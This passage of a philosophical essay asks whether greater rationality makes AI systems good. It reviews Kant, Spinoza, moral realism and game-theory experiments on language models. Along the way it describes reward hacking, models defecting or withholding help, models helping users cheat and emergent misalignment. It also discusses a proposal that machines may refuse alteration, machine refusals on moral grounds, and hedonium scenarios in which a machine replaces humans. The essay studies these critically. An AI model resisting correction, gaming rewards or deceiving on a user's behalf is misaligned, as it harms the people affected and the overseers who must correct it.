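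His other main evidence comes from psychopaths. The research he cites finds that they have trouble paying attention, controlling their impulses and foreseeing bad outcomes, even for themselves, although films tend to show them as coldly brilliant. Railton admits that people with "Machiavellian" personalities can be intelligent and do well for a long time, but they do so by exploiting a community that other people have built. In trust games, which test whether players will risk money on one another's good faith, Machiavellian players tend to choose the "economically rational" strategy. He says that no known community mainly plays this way, and that the communities that work together most effectively depart from this strategy the most.

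This evidence is weaker for machines than for people. Someone who can't foresee bad outcomes will probably both plan badly and hurt others, so a single defect could explain both, and a machine need not have it. The evidence from trust shows that learners do better when they cooperate, but they could cooperate with only some of those around them. Railton gives the example of self-driving cars that pool what they learn about driving safely. A thousand port machines could likewise share everything they knew with each other and still ignore what the citizens of Amsterdam wanted.

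A machine could also know what Hendrik wants without giving it any weight, as a swindler does. Railton recognises this, and says a machine could have a kind of empathy without feeling what others feel if it both modelled their inner states well and gave their goals weight for their own sake. Better prediction would help it model those states, but he hasn't shown that it would lead the machine to give those goals weight.

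Dung replies to Railton, as he does to Müller and Cannon, that moral understanding doesn't supply a motive. This isn't quite fair, because Railton's "sensitivity" to ethics includes responding appropriately. If a machine could learn to understand people only by coming to care about them, it would acquire the motive along with the ability. Dung agrees that an argument of this form could work. He says that to undermine the orthogonality thesis, one would have to show that a system needs particular final goals to have or learn certain abilities. Railton offers a hypothesis of roughly this kind but hasn't established it. In his abstract for the University of Oxford's *2022 Annual Uehiro Lectures in Practical Ethics (Lecture 3)* (2022), he still asks whether artificial systems could develop morally as children do, and how far such learning might go.

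### Education and moral improvement

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was then working on safety at OpenAI, argues more generally in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* that education has improved people's goals as well as their ability to achieve them. He says it widened their sympathies and led to the abolition of slavery and the emancipation of women. He concludes that nobody who believes this can accept the orthogonality thesis in practice, and proposes a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis" instead. He grants that a brilliant machine could care only about paperclips, just as some brilliant people care mostly about heroin. But he thinks somebody would normally have to make an effort to combine such intelligence with such a goal.

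The name is a joke about geometry, since "orthogonal" means "at right angles", but it can also have a precise meaning, because statisticians can treat the correlation between two quantities as the cosine of an angle. If the angle between intelligence and goodness were 90 degrees, their correlation would be zero. At 80 degrees it would be about 0.17, and differences in intelligence would account for about 3% of the variation in goodness (0.17²). At 60 degrees the correlation would be 0.5, and differences in intelligence would account for 25%. Aaronson gives no figure, but someone deciding whether to trust a machine would want to know if "pretty large" meant closer to 60 degrees or to 80.

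Aaronson calls the Second World War a test of the orthogonality thesis. He says that most academics who became Nazis were mediocrities, with a few exceptions such as Werner Heisenberg, and that the Allies won partly because their better morals attracted cleverer people. However, the Nazis drove out Jewish scientists regardless of their views on ethics, and the Allies included Stalin's Soviet Union. One war is also a very small sample. Aaronson himself says the world would have been better off if A. Q. Khan had never learned to build nuclear weapons.

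His inference also has a gap, since education may improve people by working on sympathy they already have. If Hendrik learns that overseers whip the people who produce his sugar, he may stop selling it because he already dislikes cruelty. Hume could accept this example, since the new belief only directs Hendrik's existing dislike at the sugar trade. So one can consistently believe that education improves people but would not improve a machine with no such feeling. In a discussion of *the orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, a LessWrong commenter also questioned the premise, expressing surprise that academics think college makes students more ethical and saying that the idea was worth testing.

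Aaronson's point about the structure of a machine's goals seems stronger. He doubts that powerful machines will pursue one fixed goal, because most people don't, and neither does ChatGPT. If a machine had several changeable goals, and one of them was to pursue and apply wisdom, he thinks it wouldn't kill people for the iron in their blood. He says he is enough of a moral realist to believe this. But his conclusion depends on whether wisdom includes moral truths, and on whether those truths would motivate a machine that found them.

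### Kant's route from reason to morality

Kant thought that reason could supply both the moral law and the motive to obey it. A person who acts deliberately follows some rule. A man who borrows money on a false promise, for example, follows the rule of making such promises when he needs money. If we set aside what the person happens to want, we can still ask whether the rule could hold for everyone. Kant concludes that every rational being, human or not, must act only on rules that it could will as universal laws. His argument therefore applies directly to a rational machine, whereas Spinoza's depends on how far the machine's nature agrees with ours.

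Müller and Cannon attribute to Kant the view that more rational or intelligent beings have both better moral insight and better motivation, which Hume denies. The philosopher David Chalmers wrote in *The Singularity* (2010) that if Kant was right and Hume was wrong, we will be less able to constrain the values of a superintelligent machine, but a more rational machine will have better values. On this view, engineers who tried to build a highly rational machine devoted to making paperclips or obeying a tyrant would fail.

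This holds only if the machine is rational in Kant's sense. Cleverness alone isn't enough for that, as his cool-headed villain shows. A machine could get much better at predicting markets or proving theorems without its reason having any more control over its desires.

It is also unclear whether Kant's test would rule out the paperclip machine's conduct. A reader commenting on an Oxford University Press blog post (2015) points out that Kant's principle is purely formal and doesn't direct anyone towards a particular end. The machine acts on the rule "turn whatever you can into paperclips". It could will that everyone follow this rule, even if another machine then turned it into paperclips, as long as the total number of paperclips went up.

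Another of Kant's formulas would protect Clara, because it forbids us to treat a rational being merely as a means. He argues that each rational being regards its own existence as an end in itself, and that since others do so on the same grounds, each must respect them as ends too. But the paperclip machine regards its own existence as a means to paperclips, so this argument gives it no reason to respect Clara as an end. Kant might say that such a machine isn't fully rational, but he would then need a further argument that reason requires a being to value itself as an end.

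### Moral truth and the amoralist

A different argument, which Dung takes from an earlier paper by Häggström, doesn't rely on Kant's derivation of the moral law. It has three premises.

1. Some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants (moral realism).
2. People can know these truths, so a superintelligent machine would know them.
3. Whoever sincerely judges an act to be right is thereby motivated to do it (motivational internalism).

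It seems to follow that a superintelligent machine would be motivated to act morally. Häggström accepts that if these assumptions were all true, and the motivation were strong enough to make the machine act, a machine built to make paperclips would probably give up that goal. But he is sceptical of the combination, which he calls the "Moral Realism Tall Order".

Dung says the premises are reasonably popular, and cites the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers. He reports that among metaethicists, who study what morality is and how we could know about it, 65.35% accept or lean towards moral realism and 25.88% towards anti-realism. In the same group, 41.18% accept or lean towards internalism and 44.80% towards externalism, the view that someone can sincerely judge an act right and feel no motivation to do it.

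The argument requires both realism and internalism. If the same philosophers answered both questions, somewhere between about 7% and 41% of them hold both views. The share would be about 27% if the two views were unrelated (0.6535 × 0.4118). Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, which would put the share below 27%. A vote among philosophers doesn't measure how likely a view is to be true, but one can't defend the whole argument by saying that most experts accept it.

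The second premise needs more support than it usually gets. In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) compares moral truths with theorems, which a human, a machine and an extraterrestrial could all prove. But mathematicians largely agree on what counts as a proof, whereas moral philosophers have no comparable test. If two moral outlooks were both consistent, a machine could remove every contradiction from its beliefs and still settle on the false one. Sekatskaya says only that people and machines have a decent chance of agreeing about moral truths if those truths resemble mathematical ones.

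Critics usually attack the third premise with the *amoralist*, someone who understands morality very well but doesn't care about it. Willem, for example, is an ethics professor who writes excellent papers on promising and gives his friends wise advice, but cheats his landlord whenever he can get away with it. He says he knows that he ought to pay, but that the thought has never moved him.

Strong internalists can accept that someone like Willem exists, but they deny that he sincerely judges that he ought to pay. He may be using "ought" in what R. M. Hare, cited by Dung, called an "inverted commas" sense, to mean roughly "what other people call an obligation". Or he may use the word correctly without fully grasping the concept, as someone blind from birth might use "red".

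Dung concludes that internalism tells us what counts as a sincere moral judgement, not what a clever system will do. Similarly, the rule that no bachelor is married doesn't stop a bachelor from getting married, but we can't call him a bachelor afterwards. If the port machine says that killing is wrong and then kills everyone in Clara's street, internalism implies that it wasn't making a sincere moral judgement, which, as Dung says, isn't comforting.

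His objection shows that the argument uses "know" in two senses. If knowing what is right means giving correct answers to moral questions, a superintelligent machine may well know it, but so does Willem. If it means making moral judgements that motivate you, Willem doesn't know what is right, and becoming cleverer wouldn't change that. Defining superintelligence to include this second kind of knowledge would be as little use as defining "fully rational" so that only someone good qualifies.

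A bolder claim is that any mind that really understood what Clara's pain was like would come to care about it. This is a claim about how minds work, so it needs empirical evidence. Dung suggests that psychopaths may be real amoralists, which would count against the claim. Railton's evidence makes them less clear counterexamples, since people who can't foresee their own suffering may not understand anyone else's very well either.

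Many internalists hold only the weaker view that a moral judgement motivates a person who is psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine might be neither. Dung adds that many internalists think other motives can outweigh the moral one.

### What would overpower moral knowledge?

Spinoza held a view of this last kind. In Part 4, Proposition 8, he argues that knowledge of good and evil is nothing but pleasure or pain, so far as we are conscious of it. What is good for us gives us pleasure, and the pleasure and our awareness of it are the same thing, conceived in two ways. Someone who felt nothing at the thought of some good would therefore not know that it was good, even if he had learned the word. In Proposition 19 Spinoza infers that everyone necessarily desires what he judges to be good.

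However, "good" here means good for the person who judges. Spinoza would expect Willem to be moved by a threat to his own health, but needs the argument of Proposition 37 to connect the landlord's good with Willem's. A machine might likewise be moved by damage to itself but not by harm to Clara.

Even genuine knowledge can fail to restrain a desire. Spinoza returns to his example of the sun, which still looks near after we learn how far away it is (note to Proposition 1). In the same way, Clara may know that a second bottle of wine will be bad for her and still want it. The truth of what she knows doesn't weaken her desire. Only a stronger emotion can restrain it (Proposition 14).

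Her knowledge is at a disadvantage here, because the wine and the merry company strengthen the rival desire from outside (Proposition 15) and the headache is still to come (Proposition 16). In Proposition 17 Spinoza adds that such knowledge is overcome even more easily if the harm may never come. He quotes Ecclesiastes, that whoever increases knowledge increases sorrow, but says he isn't recommending ignorance, because we have to know what reason can't do before we can determine what it can.

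Spinoza wrote this about people, and it applies only partly to the port machine. Clara gives in because a future headache seems faint beside the wine in front of her. A machine might represent next year's flood as accurately as today's tide, so Propositions 16 and 17 might not apply to it. Other outside causes could still overpower what it knew, such as a threat from its owners to switch it off unless it cleared Clara's street. They might also send it false reports that she had already moved out, though this would mislead the machine more than overpower it. In either case the machine would be like a frightened or deceived person, and more power and understanding might help it do what it knew was right.

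But the strongest motive competing with the machine's moral knowledge might come from its own final goal. Suppose its moral knowledge gives it a real motive to spare an occupied house, worth 20 units to it, and every thousand paperclips are worth 1 unit. If Clara's house would make 10,000 paperclips, the machine leaves it alone, because the paperclips are worth only 10 units. If the house would make 50,000, they are worth 50 units and the machine pulls it down. Internalism is true of the machine in both cases, since its moral knowledge motivates it even when the paperclips outweigh that motive.

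Weakness of will is the traditional philosophical name for seeing what is right and doing something else. The machine doesn't have this weakness, because it always does what its combined motives favour. Unlike Clara, who may regret the second bottle in the morning, it would make the same choice again. We could make the machine calmer, more consistent and more far-sighted without making Clara any safer, because her safety depends on the ratio of 20 to 50. The machine could write equally good essays on ethics whatever that ratio was.

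### Would people want what a good machine did?

Even if the machine knew what was right and always did it, people might not like the result. They would like it only if the true morality protected human beings and its demands were reasonably close to what people want.

Häggström points to a passage in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in which neither condition holds. Suppose only the balance of pleasure over suffering matters. A morally correct machine would have strong reasons to turn matter into "hedonium", the arrangement of matter that produces the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains fall far short of that, so the machine would replace us. Bostrom suggests a compromise in which people keep the Milky Way and the rest of the accessible universe becomes hedonium. But a machine that strictly followed this morality would refuse, because converting the Milky Way as well would produce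 more pleasure. Müller and Cannon also think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, and that these might persuade a superintelligent being.

Less extreme disagreements seem more likely. The port machine might conclude that animal suffering matters as much as human suffering, and refuse to load cattle ships. Spinoza would have called this superstition. According to Sekatskaya, if moral realism is true, a machine that is a moral agent will depart from human values only where they are wrong, and will then have a duty to disobey us. Disobedience can sometimes be an advantage. An eighteenth-century merchant would have wanted a machine that ran his slave ships efficiently, but we would now be glad if it had refused.

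The difficulty is that the merchant would have thought it was broken. The owners of the port would have the same problem with the cattle. Let them start with a 20% chance that their machine has found the true morality, and assume that a machine with a false one would refuse to load cattle 30% of the time. If they think that a morally correct machine would refuse 90% of the time, its refusal should raise their confidence in it to about 43%:

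(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 0.43

If they think a correct machine would refuse only 10% of the time, the same refusal should lower their confidence to about 8%. So they will take the refusal as evidence of insight if they already suspect that shipping cattle is wrong, and as evidence of a fault if they don't. The machine could help by giving them arguments they could check. But a machine that reasons better than any person could also make a bad argument look convincing.

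Sekatskaya calls it "natural alignment" when a machine comes to share our moral values, or keeps them, without anyone forcing it to. Her argument from moral realism moves too quickly. She says that recognising an obligation doesn't necessitate acting on it, because a free agent can do wrong, but then concludes that a genuine moral agent *will* follow the true morality. Willem recognises many obligations, at least in words, but that doesn't guarantee he will act on them.

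She describes a second route, which doesn't require realism. Sharks and dolphins evolved similar bodies because they face similar problems, and intelligent social beings might arrive at similar norms in the same way. For example, a species whose members freely killed one another would probably die out. But Sekatskaya says this works only while cooperation benefits everyone involved, and a norm against killing members of one's own group protects Clara only if the machine counts her as a member.

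A machine that had acquired a moral sense might also be able to delete it. To explain why it might choose not to, Sekatskaya imagines a "Psychopathy Pill" that would stop us caring about babies. Most of us would refuse to take it, even for a reward and even if we were certain to escape any consequences, because we care about babies now. This is a good answer to those who assume that a machine would delete its morality as soon as it could. But the paperclip machine would protect its goal for the same reason, so the argument helps only if the machine already cares about people.

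Sekatskaya thinks a machine would keep its moral sense only if it identified with its values and people stopped forcing them on it. She would therefore give such machines a legal right not to be altered without their consent. But a person who cares about babies doesn't usually stop caring when someone treats her unjustly, so it isn't obvious why a machine's concern for us should depend on how we treat it. If it did, it would be more like keeping a bargain than like the steady concern that makes someone good. The right would also protect a machine whose morality was mistaken. If it sincerely believed that hedonium should replace us, it could refuse to be altered, and we could change its mind only by argument.

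## Current AI systems: whether more capable models behave better

Researchers can test language models, unlike the imaginary port machine. Companies train these programs to predict the next words in huge amounts of text, and then train them further to be helpful. *Reasoning models* are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. Experiments on these systems can show whether greater capability, or more reasoning before acting, goes with better conduct, but not what a fully rational being would do, because nobody has one to test. A company that trains a new model to reason better also tends to change its data and its safety training, so any of these changes could explain a difference in behavior.

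### Skill at collecting a reward

Most leading systems go through *reinforcement learning*. The system tries something, a formula called the reward function scores the result, and training strengthens whatever raised the score. Dung argues that designers can use this method to make a system excellent at collecting almost any reward. Even a large, sophisticated model can learn to maximise a video-game score. If the reward function is badly chosen, the system may find an unintended way to score, such as moving in circles to collect points instead of playing the game properly. Dung thinks the reward function fixes the system's final goal, so he concludes that goals and skill are independent in such systems, much as the orthogonality thesis claims.

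He cautions that a system won't learn if rewards come too rarely. By a "goal" he means only a pattern in behaviour, and his argument may not extend to systems that learn purely by imitating examples, which some philosophers think can't have goals at all. He also leaves open whether designers could use any reward they liked to train a system for a wide range of complex real-world tasks. If only some rewards produced such broad ability, a very capable system could have only a limited range of goals. A defender of the weak form of the claim, that more rationality makes goodness more likely, could build on this by pointing out that a video game needs only a narrow skill.

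Dung also infers a machine's goal from its reward too quickly. If the port machine earns a reward whenever the harbourmaster marks a ship as cleared, it might come to aim at clearing ships, at pleasing the harbourmaster, or at getting the mark by any means. Each aim would earn the same score until the harbourmaster made a mistake. But this objection doesn't help those who expect reason to produce goodness, because if it is right, designers could reward good conduct and still get a bad goal.

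### Reasoning models in social dilemmas

Several experiments use the *public goods game*. In one version, each of four players has 100 points and either keeps them or puts them into a common fund. The experimenter doubles the fund and divides it equally among the players, so each contributor gets back only 50 points from her own contribution. If everyone contributes, each player ends with 200 points, and if nobody does, each keeps 100. But a player who keeps her points while the other three contribute ends with 250.

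In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) compared four pairs of models, each with one model that used explicit reasoning and one that did not. They ran each model 100 times in this game and 100 times in a single prisoner's dilemma. They also gave each model 100 points and asked how many it would give to a partner who had none. The table shows how many times out of 100 each model cooperated in the first two games, and the average share it gave away in the third.

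| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game | Share given away |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 (OpenAI) | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 | 50% → 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking (Google) | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 | 47% → 30% |
| DeepSeek V3 → R1 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 | 49% → 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking (Anthropic) | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 | 41% → 32% |

The reasoning model was less generous in every comparison. OpenAI's o1 was also less willing than GPT-4o to give up points to punish someone who had taken points from a third player. It did so in 59 trials, compared with 98 for GPT-4o. Punishment results were mixed in the DeepSeek and Claude pairs.

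Li and Shirado then put GPT-4o and o1 into groups of four for ten rounds. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o because it took a share of what GPT-4o contributed. But all-o1 groups earned an average of 740 points, compared with 3,932 for all-GPT-4o groups. This result need not count against Spinoza's view, since points, like the loaf, are a good that players compete for.

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, found a similar difference in a longer game. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds, and in each round every copy received 20 tokens to keep or contribute. Each copy also chose between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and a group whose members couldn't. The four models without explicit reasoning contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average. The reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview contributed 5.4 and 9.2,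 although the researchers could afford only one run of o1-preview. In the human experiment on which the game was based, people contributed 18.3.

These results count against the weak form, at least for models of that period. But neither team told the models what to aim for. Li and Shirado's instructions gave the points that each choice would earn, but did not specify whether a player should care about its own total or everyone's. A model aiming for the highest group total would conclude that it should contribute, because each 100 points in the fund become 200. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game, o1-mini explained that contributing nothing would "maximize my own payoff". It worked out the means to a selfish end that nobody had asked it to adopt, as Hume would expect if the model already had that end.

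Li and Shirado suggest that training explains why models are generous when they answer at once but less cooperative when they reason first. Companies use human ratings to train models to be cooperative, which would explain the generosity. The techniques for reasoning draw partly on research on beating experts at poker, where one player can win only what another loses. The link to poker is speculative, and Li and Shirado say that further work is needed. They also acknowledge that careful reasoning could lead a differently trained model to cooperate more.

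### The same model with more reasoning

A more informative test takes one model and varies only how much it reasons.

Li and Shirado tested GPT-4o in the public goods game with and without step-by-step reasoning. It contributed in 96% of trials when it answered directly, but in only 33% when it had to work through 15 steps first. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and choose again also cut its cooperation by more than half. In one trial with five steps, GPT-4o's last step was to consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest, so it introduced the selfish goal while reasoning.

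Extended thinking made little difference to cooperation in other models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can be run with or without it, and with it the model made four fewer cooperative choices per 100 in the prisoner's dilemma and six fewer in the public goods game. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested two later models both ways on ten cooperation games. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without extra thinking and 26.5% with it, and Claude Haiku 4.5's two cooperation rates differed by half a percentage point.

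OpenAI's o3-mini, which has a setting for how much it reasons, moved in the opposite direction. In the game with rewards and punishments, its average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens on the low setting to 11.1 on the medium one and 12.6 on the high one. A defender of the weak form would hope for this kind of result. However, the high setting had only one run, and the copies earned less as they contributed more. Their average earnings fell from 43.7 tokens a round on the low setting to 37 on the high one, below the 40 that each would have received if nobody had contributed, rewarded or punished. This was probably because they also used more punishment relative to rewards, and each punishment cost the punisher one token and took three from its target, a loss of four tokens to the group.

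Reasoning therefore made one model much less cooperative, left others almost unchanged and made another contribute more. These results don't support the weak form, but they don't show that reasoning makes a model selfish either.

### Newer models and the last round

The newest experiment suggests that the large drop of 2025 was not permanent. De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, had models play 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a scripted partner. Three older models without explicit reasoning cooperated in about 43% to 57% of rounds, while three newer reasoning models, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, cooperated in 52% to 57%. The newer models adapted closely to the partner's behavior, cooperating in 91% of rounds with a generous partner and 18% with one that kept exploiting them.

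De Melo and colleagues also used a *harmony game*, in which cooperating earns a player more whatever the other does. The older models cooperated in only about 60% of rounds, sometimes because they were copying a partner who had chosen badly. The newer ones always cooperated. This is a clear gain in understanding, and it made the models better partners. But Kant's shopkeeper would also cooperate here, out of self-interest, so the game can't show whether a model would treat others well against its own interest.

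The last round of the prisoner's dilemma is a better test of that, because the partner can no longer retaliate. When the partner had been generous, Claude 4.6 always cooperated in this round and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3 always cooperated if it was told the partner had a good reputation, and otherwise only sometimes. All three had understood the harmony game perfectly, so a lack of understanding doesn't seem to explain why they differed. De Melo and colleagues caution that reasoning was not the only difference between the older and newer models.

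Affonso also found that models with similar skills behaved differently, in a much larger set of 25 models from seven developers. Their scores for coordinating with other players and for thinking ahead were fairly close, but their rates of cooperation ran from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso could predict a model's cooperation better from the company that had trained it than from its size, its generation or whether it was a reasoning model. Cooperation fell from 50.3% in OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in the newer GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8.3% in Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% in the newer Gemini 3 Flash. If greater capability reliably improved conduct, newer models from both companies should have become more cooperative.

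Some of Affonso's figures support the weak form. Anthropic's larger models cooperated in 69% to 71.5% of choices, compared with about 40% for its cheaper Haiku models, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached 48.4% while the small GPT-5 models were close to zero. Affonso suggests that larger models can better represent the cooperative norms in the text they learned from. This resembles Railton's idea that moral learning and general learning develop together. However, the larger models faced only scripted opponents, usually with one trial per pairing, whereas most of the smaller models also played one another. Part of the gap may come from this difference in opponents, but that wouldn't explain the low rate for GPT-5 Nano, which cooperated only 2.1% of the time even when its opponent had just cooperated.

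In ten-round games, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in the final round, while Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in most games until the ninth round and never in the tenth. People in such experiments usually cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in the final round. Affonso takes the Claude result to mean that the model values cooperation for its own sake, but admits that Claude may simply not apply the reasoning that favours a final betrayal. If so, a model that reasoned better might defect. Observers could not have distinguished these explanations using only the model's choices before the last round.

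Small changes in a game can also affect behaviour more than the difference between two models does. *The Memory Curse* (2026) varied how many past rounds a model could see. In one game, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, playing without explicit reasoning, cooperated 99.3% of the time when it saw three past rounds and never when it saw five. A company that tested it only with three would have judged it very cooperative.

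Games with points also leave out much of what people mean by good conduct. Affonso cites a 2025 study by Nils Köbis and colleagues, who asked language models and people to act dishonestly on someone else's behalf. The models complied in 79% to 98% of cases, while people complied in 42%, and newer models were harder to correct than older ones. A model that shares points fairly with a stranger in a game might still help its user cheat a stranger.

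### When helping costs nothing

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) describes a test in which ten copies of a model worked on tasks for 20 rounds. Each task required four pieces of information that other copies might hold. This information was more like Euclid's proof than the loaf, because a copy that sent a piece also kept it, and paid nothing to send it. The researchers told every copy to cooperate and to maximise the whole group's revenue, so this time the models were given an end that included the others.

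A simple program that always asked for what it needed and sent what others asked for completed about 204 tasks. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79% of that total and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 reached 65%. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17%, although the less capable o3-mini reached 50%.

A further experiment by Yadav and colleagues showed that the comparison between o3 and o3-mini is misleading. When software made all the requests, so that the copies of each model mainly had to decide whether to answer them, o3 achieved 15% of the ideal total and o3-mini 17%. When software answered all the requests, o3 achieved 95% and o3-mini 92%. So both models could do the work, but both often failed to send what others needed, and the more capable model was only slightly less cooperative. When software made the requests, Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved 99% and Claude Sonnet 4 achieved 91%.

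Yadav and colleagues also read the reasoning that the copies wrote before acting. They concluded that the poor cooperators had often withheld information by choice, not because they misunderstood the task, though they allow that a model's written reasoning may justify a choice without having caused it. A 10% bonus for sharing made these models much more cooperative. Without it, they often failed to share even though they could reason well about the tasks and had nothing to lose. This counts against the hope that rational machines will help one another whenever helping does them no harm. Spinoza would reply that these models weren't led by reason in his sense, and the experiment could not show that they were.

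Across all eight models that Yadav and colleagues tested, the correlation between general capability and performance was 0.16, which is an angle of about 81 degrees in the terms of Aaronson's "Pretty Large Angle Thesis". But with only eight models, the data are compatible with any correlation from about −0.6 to 0.8, by the usual approximation, so they can't rule out a much smaller angle. Performance here is the number of tasks a group finished, which depends on competence as well as willingness to help. The study does show that a capable model can be a poor cooperator, but not how closely capability and cooperation are related in general.

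### How good and bad conduct spread

Researchers including Jan Betley have reported *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on bad responses to a narrow set of tasks begins to behave badly well beyond those tasks. One explanation is that a model learns to imitate many different characters from the text it first trains on, and that later training selects one of them. Training on bad answers to one kind of question would then select a bad character, which the model would also imitate when answering other questions.

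Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, tested whether good conduct spreads too. They started with Mistral 7B, a small model they had trained only to be helpful. More than 90% of its responses to a set of harmful requests were unsafe. They then trained copies of it on 1,000 examples, half ordinary helpful answers and half safe answers to harmful requests. Another model had written the safe answers to follow one of four short statements of principle, based on the consequences of actions, moral rules, virtue, or obedience to human authority.

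Some copies were trained on safe answers to only one kind of request, either harassment or illegal acts, but still became much safer across all kinds of request. Even the worst of them gave harmful responses about 56 percentage points less often than the original model. Training also changed the copies' moral outlooks. When Del Pinal and colleagues asked the copies to respond to 360 statements, those trained on consequentialist answers had become more likely to endorse judging acts by their results, and those trained on rule-based answers more likely to endorse following moral rules. The results were less clear for obedience, and among the copies trained on a broad range of requests, the obedient one was the least safe. This is perhaps unsurprising, since the harmful requests came from the people it was trained to obey.

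This gives some support to Railton's suggestion that moral learning can carry over from one situation to another. Good conduct would be much harder to teach if a model had to learn separately to refuse to help with harassment, fraud and bomb-making. But bad conduct carries over from examples in the same way, so this kind of learning doesn't favour goodness.

The experiment also separates conduct from capability better than most comparisons between companies' models. Del Pinal and colleagues started with the same model each time and used the same number of examples, and 500 safe answers probably did not make it much more intelligent. Yet its conduct improved greatly, and its moral opinions depended on which principles had shaped those answers. Training is enough to explain both changes. A defender of the claim that reason leads to goodness could reply that a 7-billion-parameter model is too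 simple to reason its way to a moral view, and that a more capable one might correct the principles it had learned. To test that, researchers would have to train much stronger models on different principles and see whether their views converged as they reasoned for longer. Even if the models came to express the same views, that would not show that they were good, since Willem, the ethics professor who cheats his landlord, would also do well on a questionnaire.
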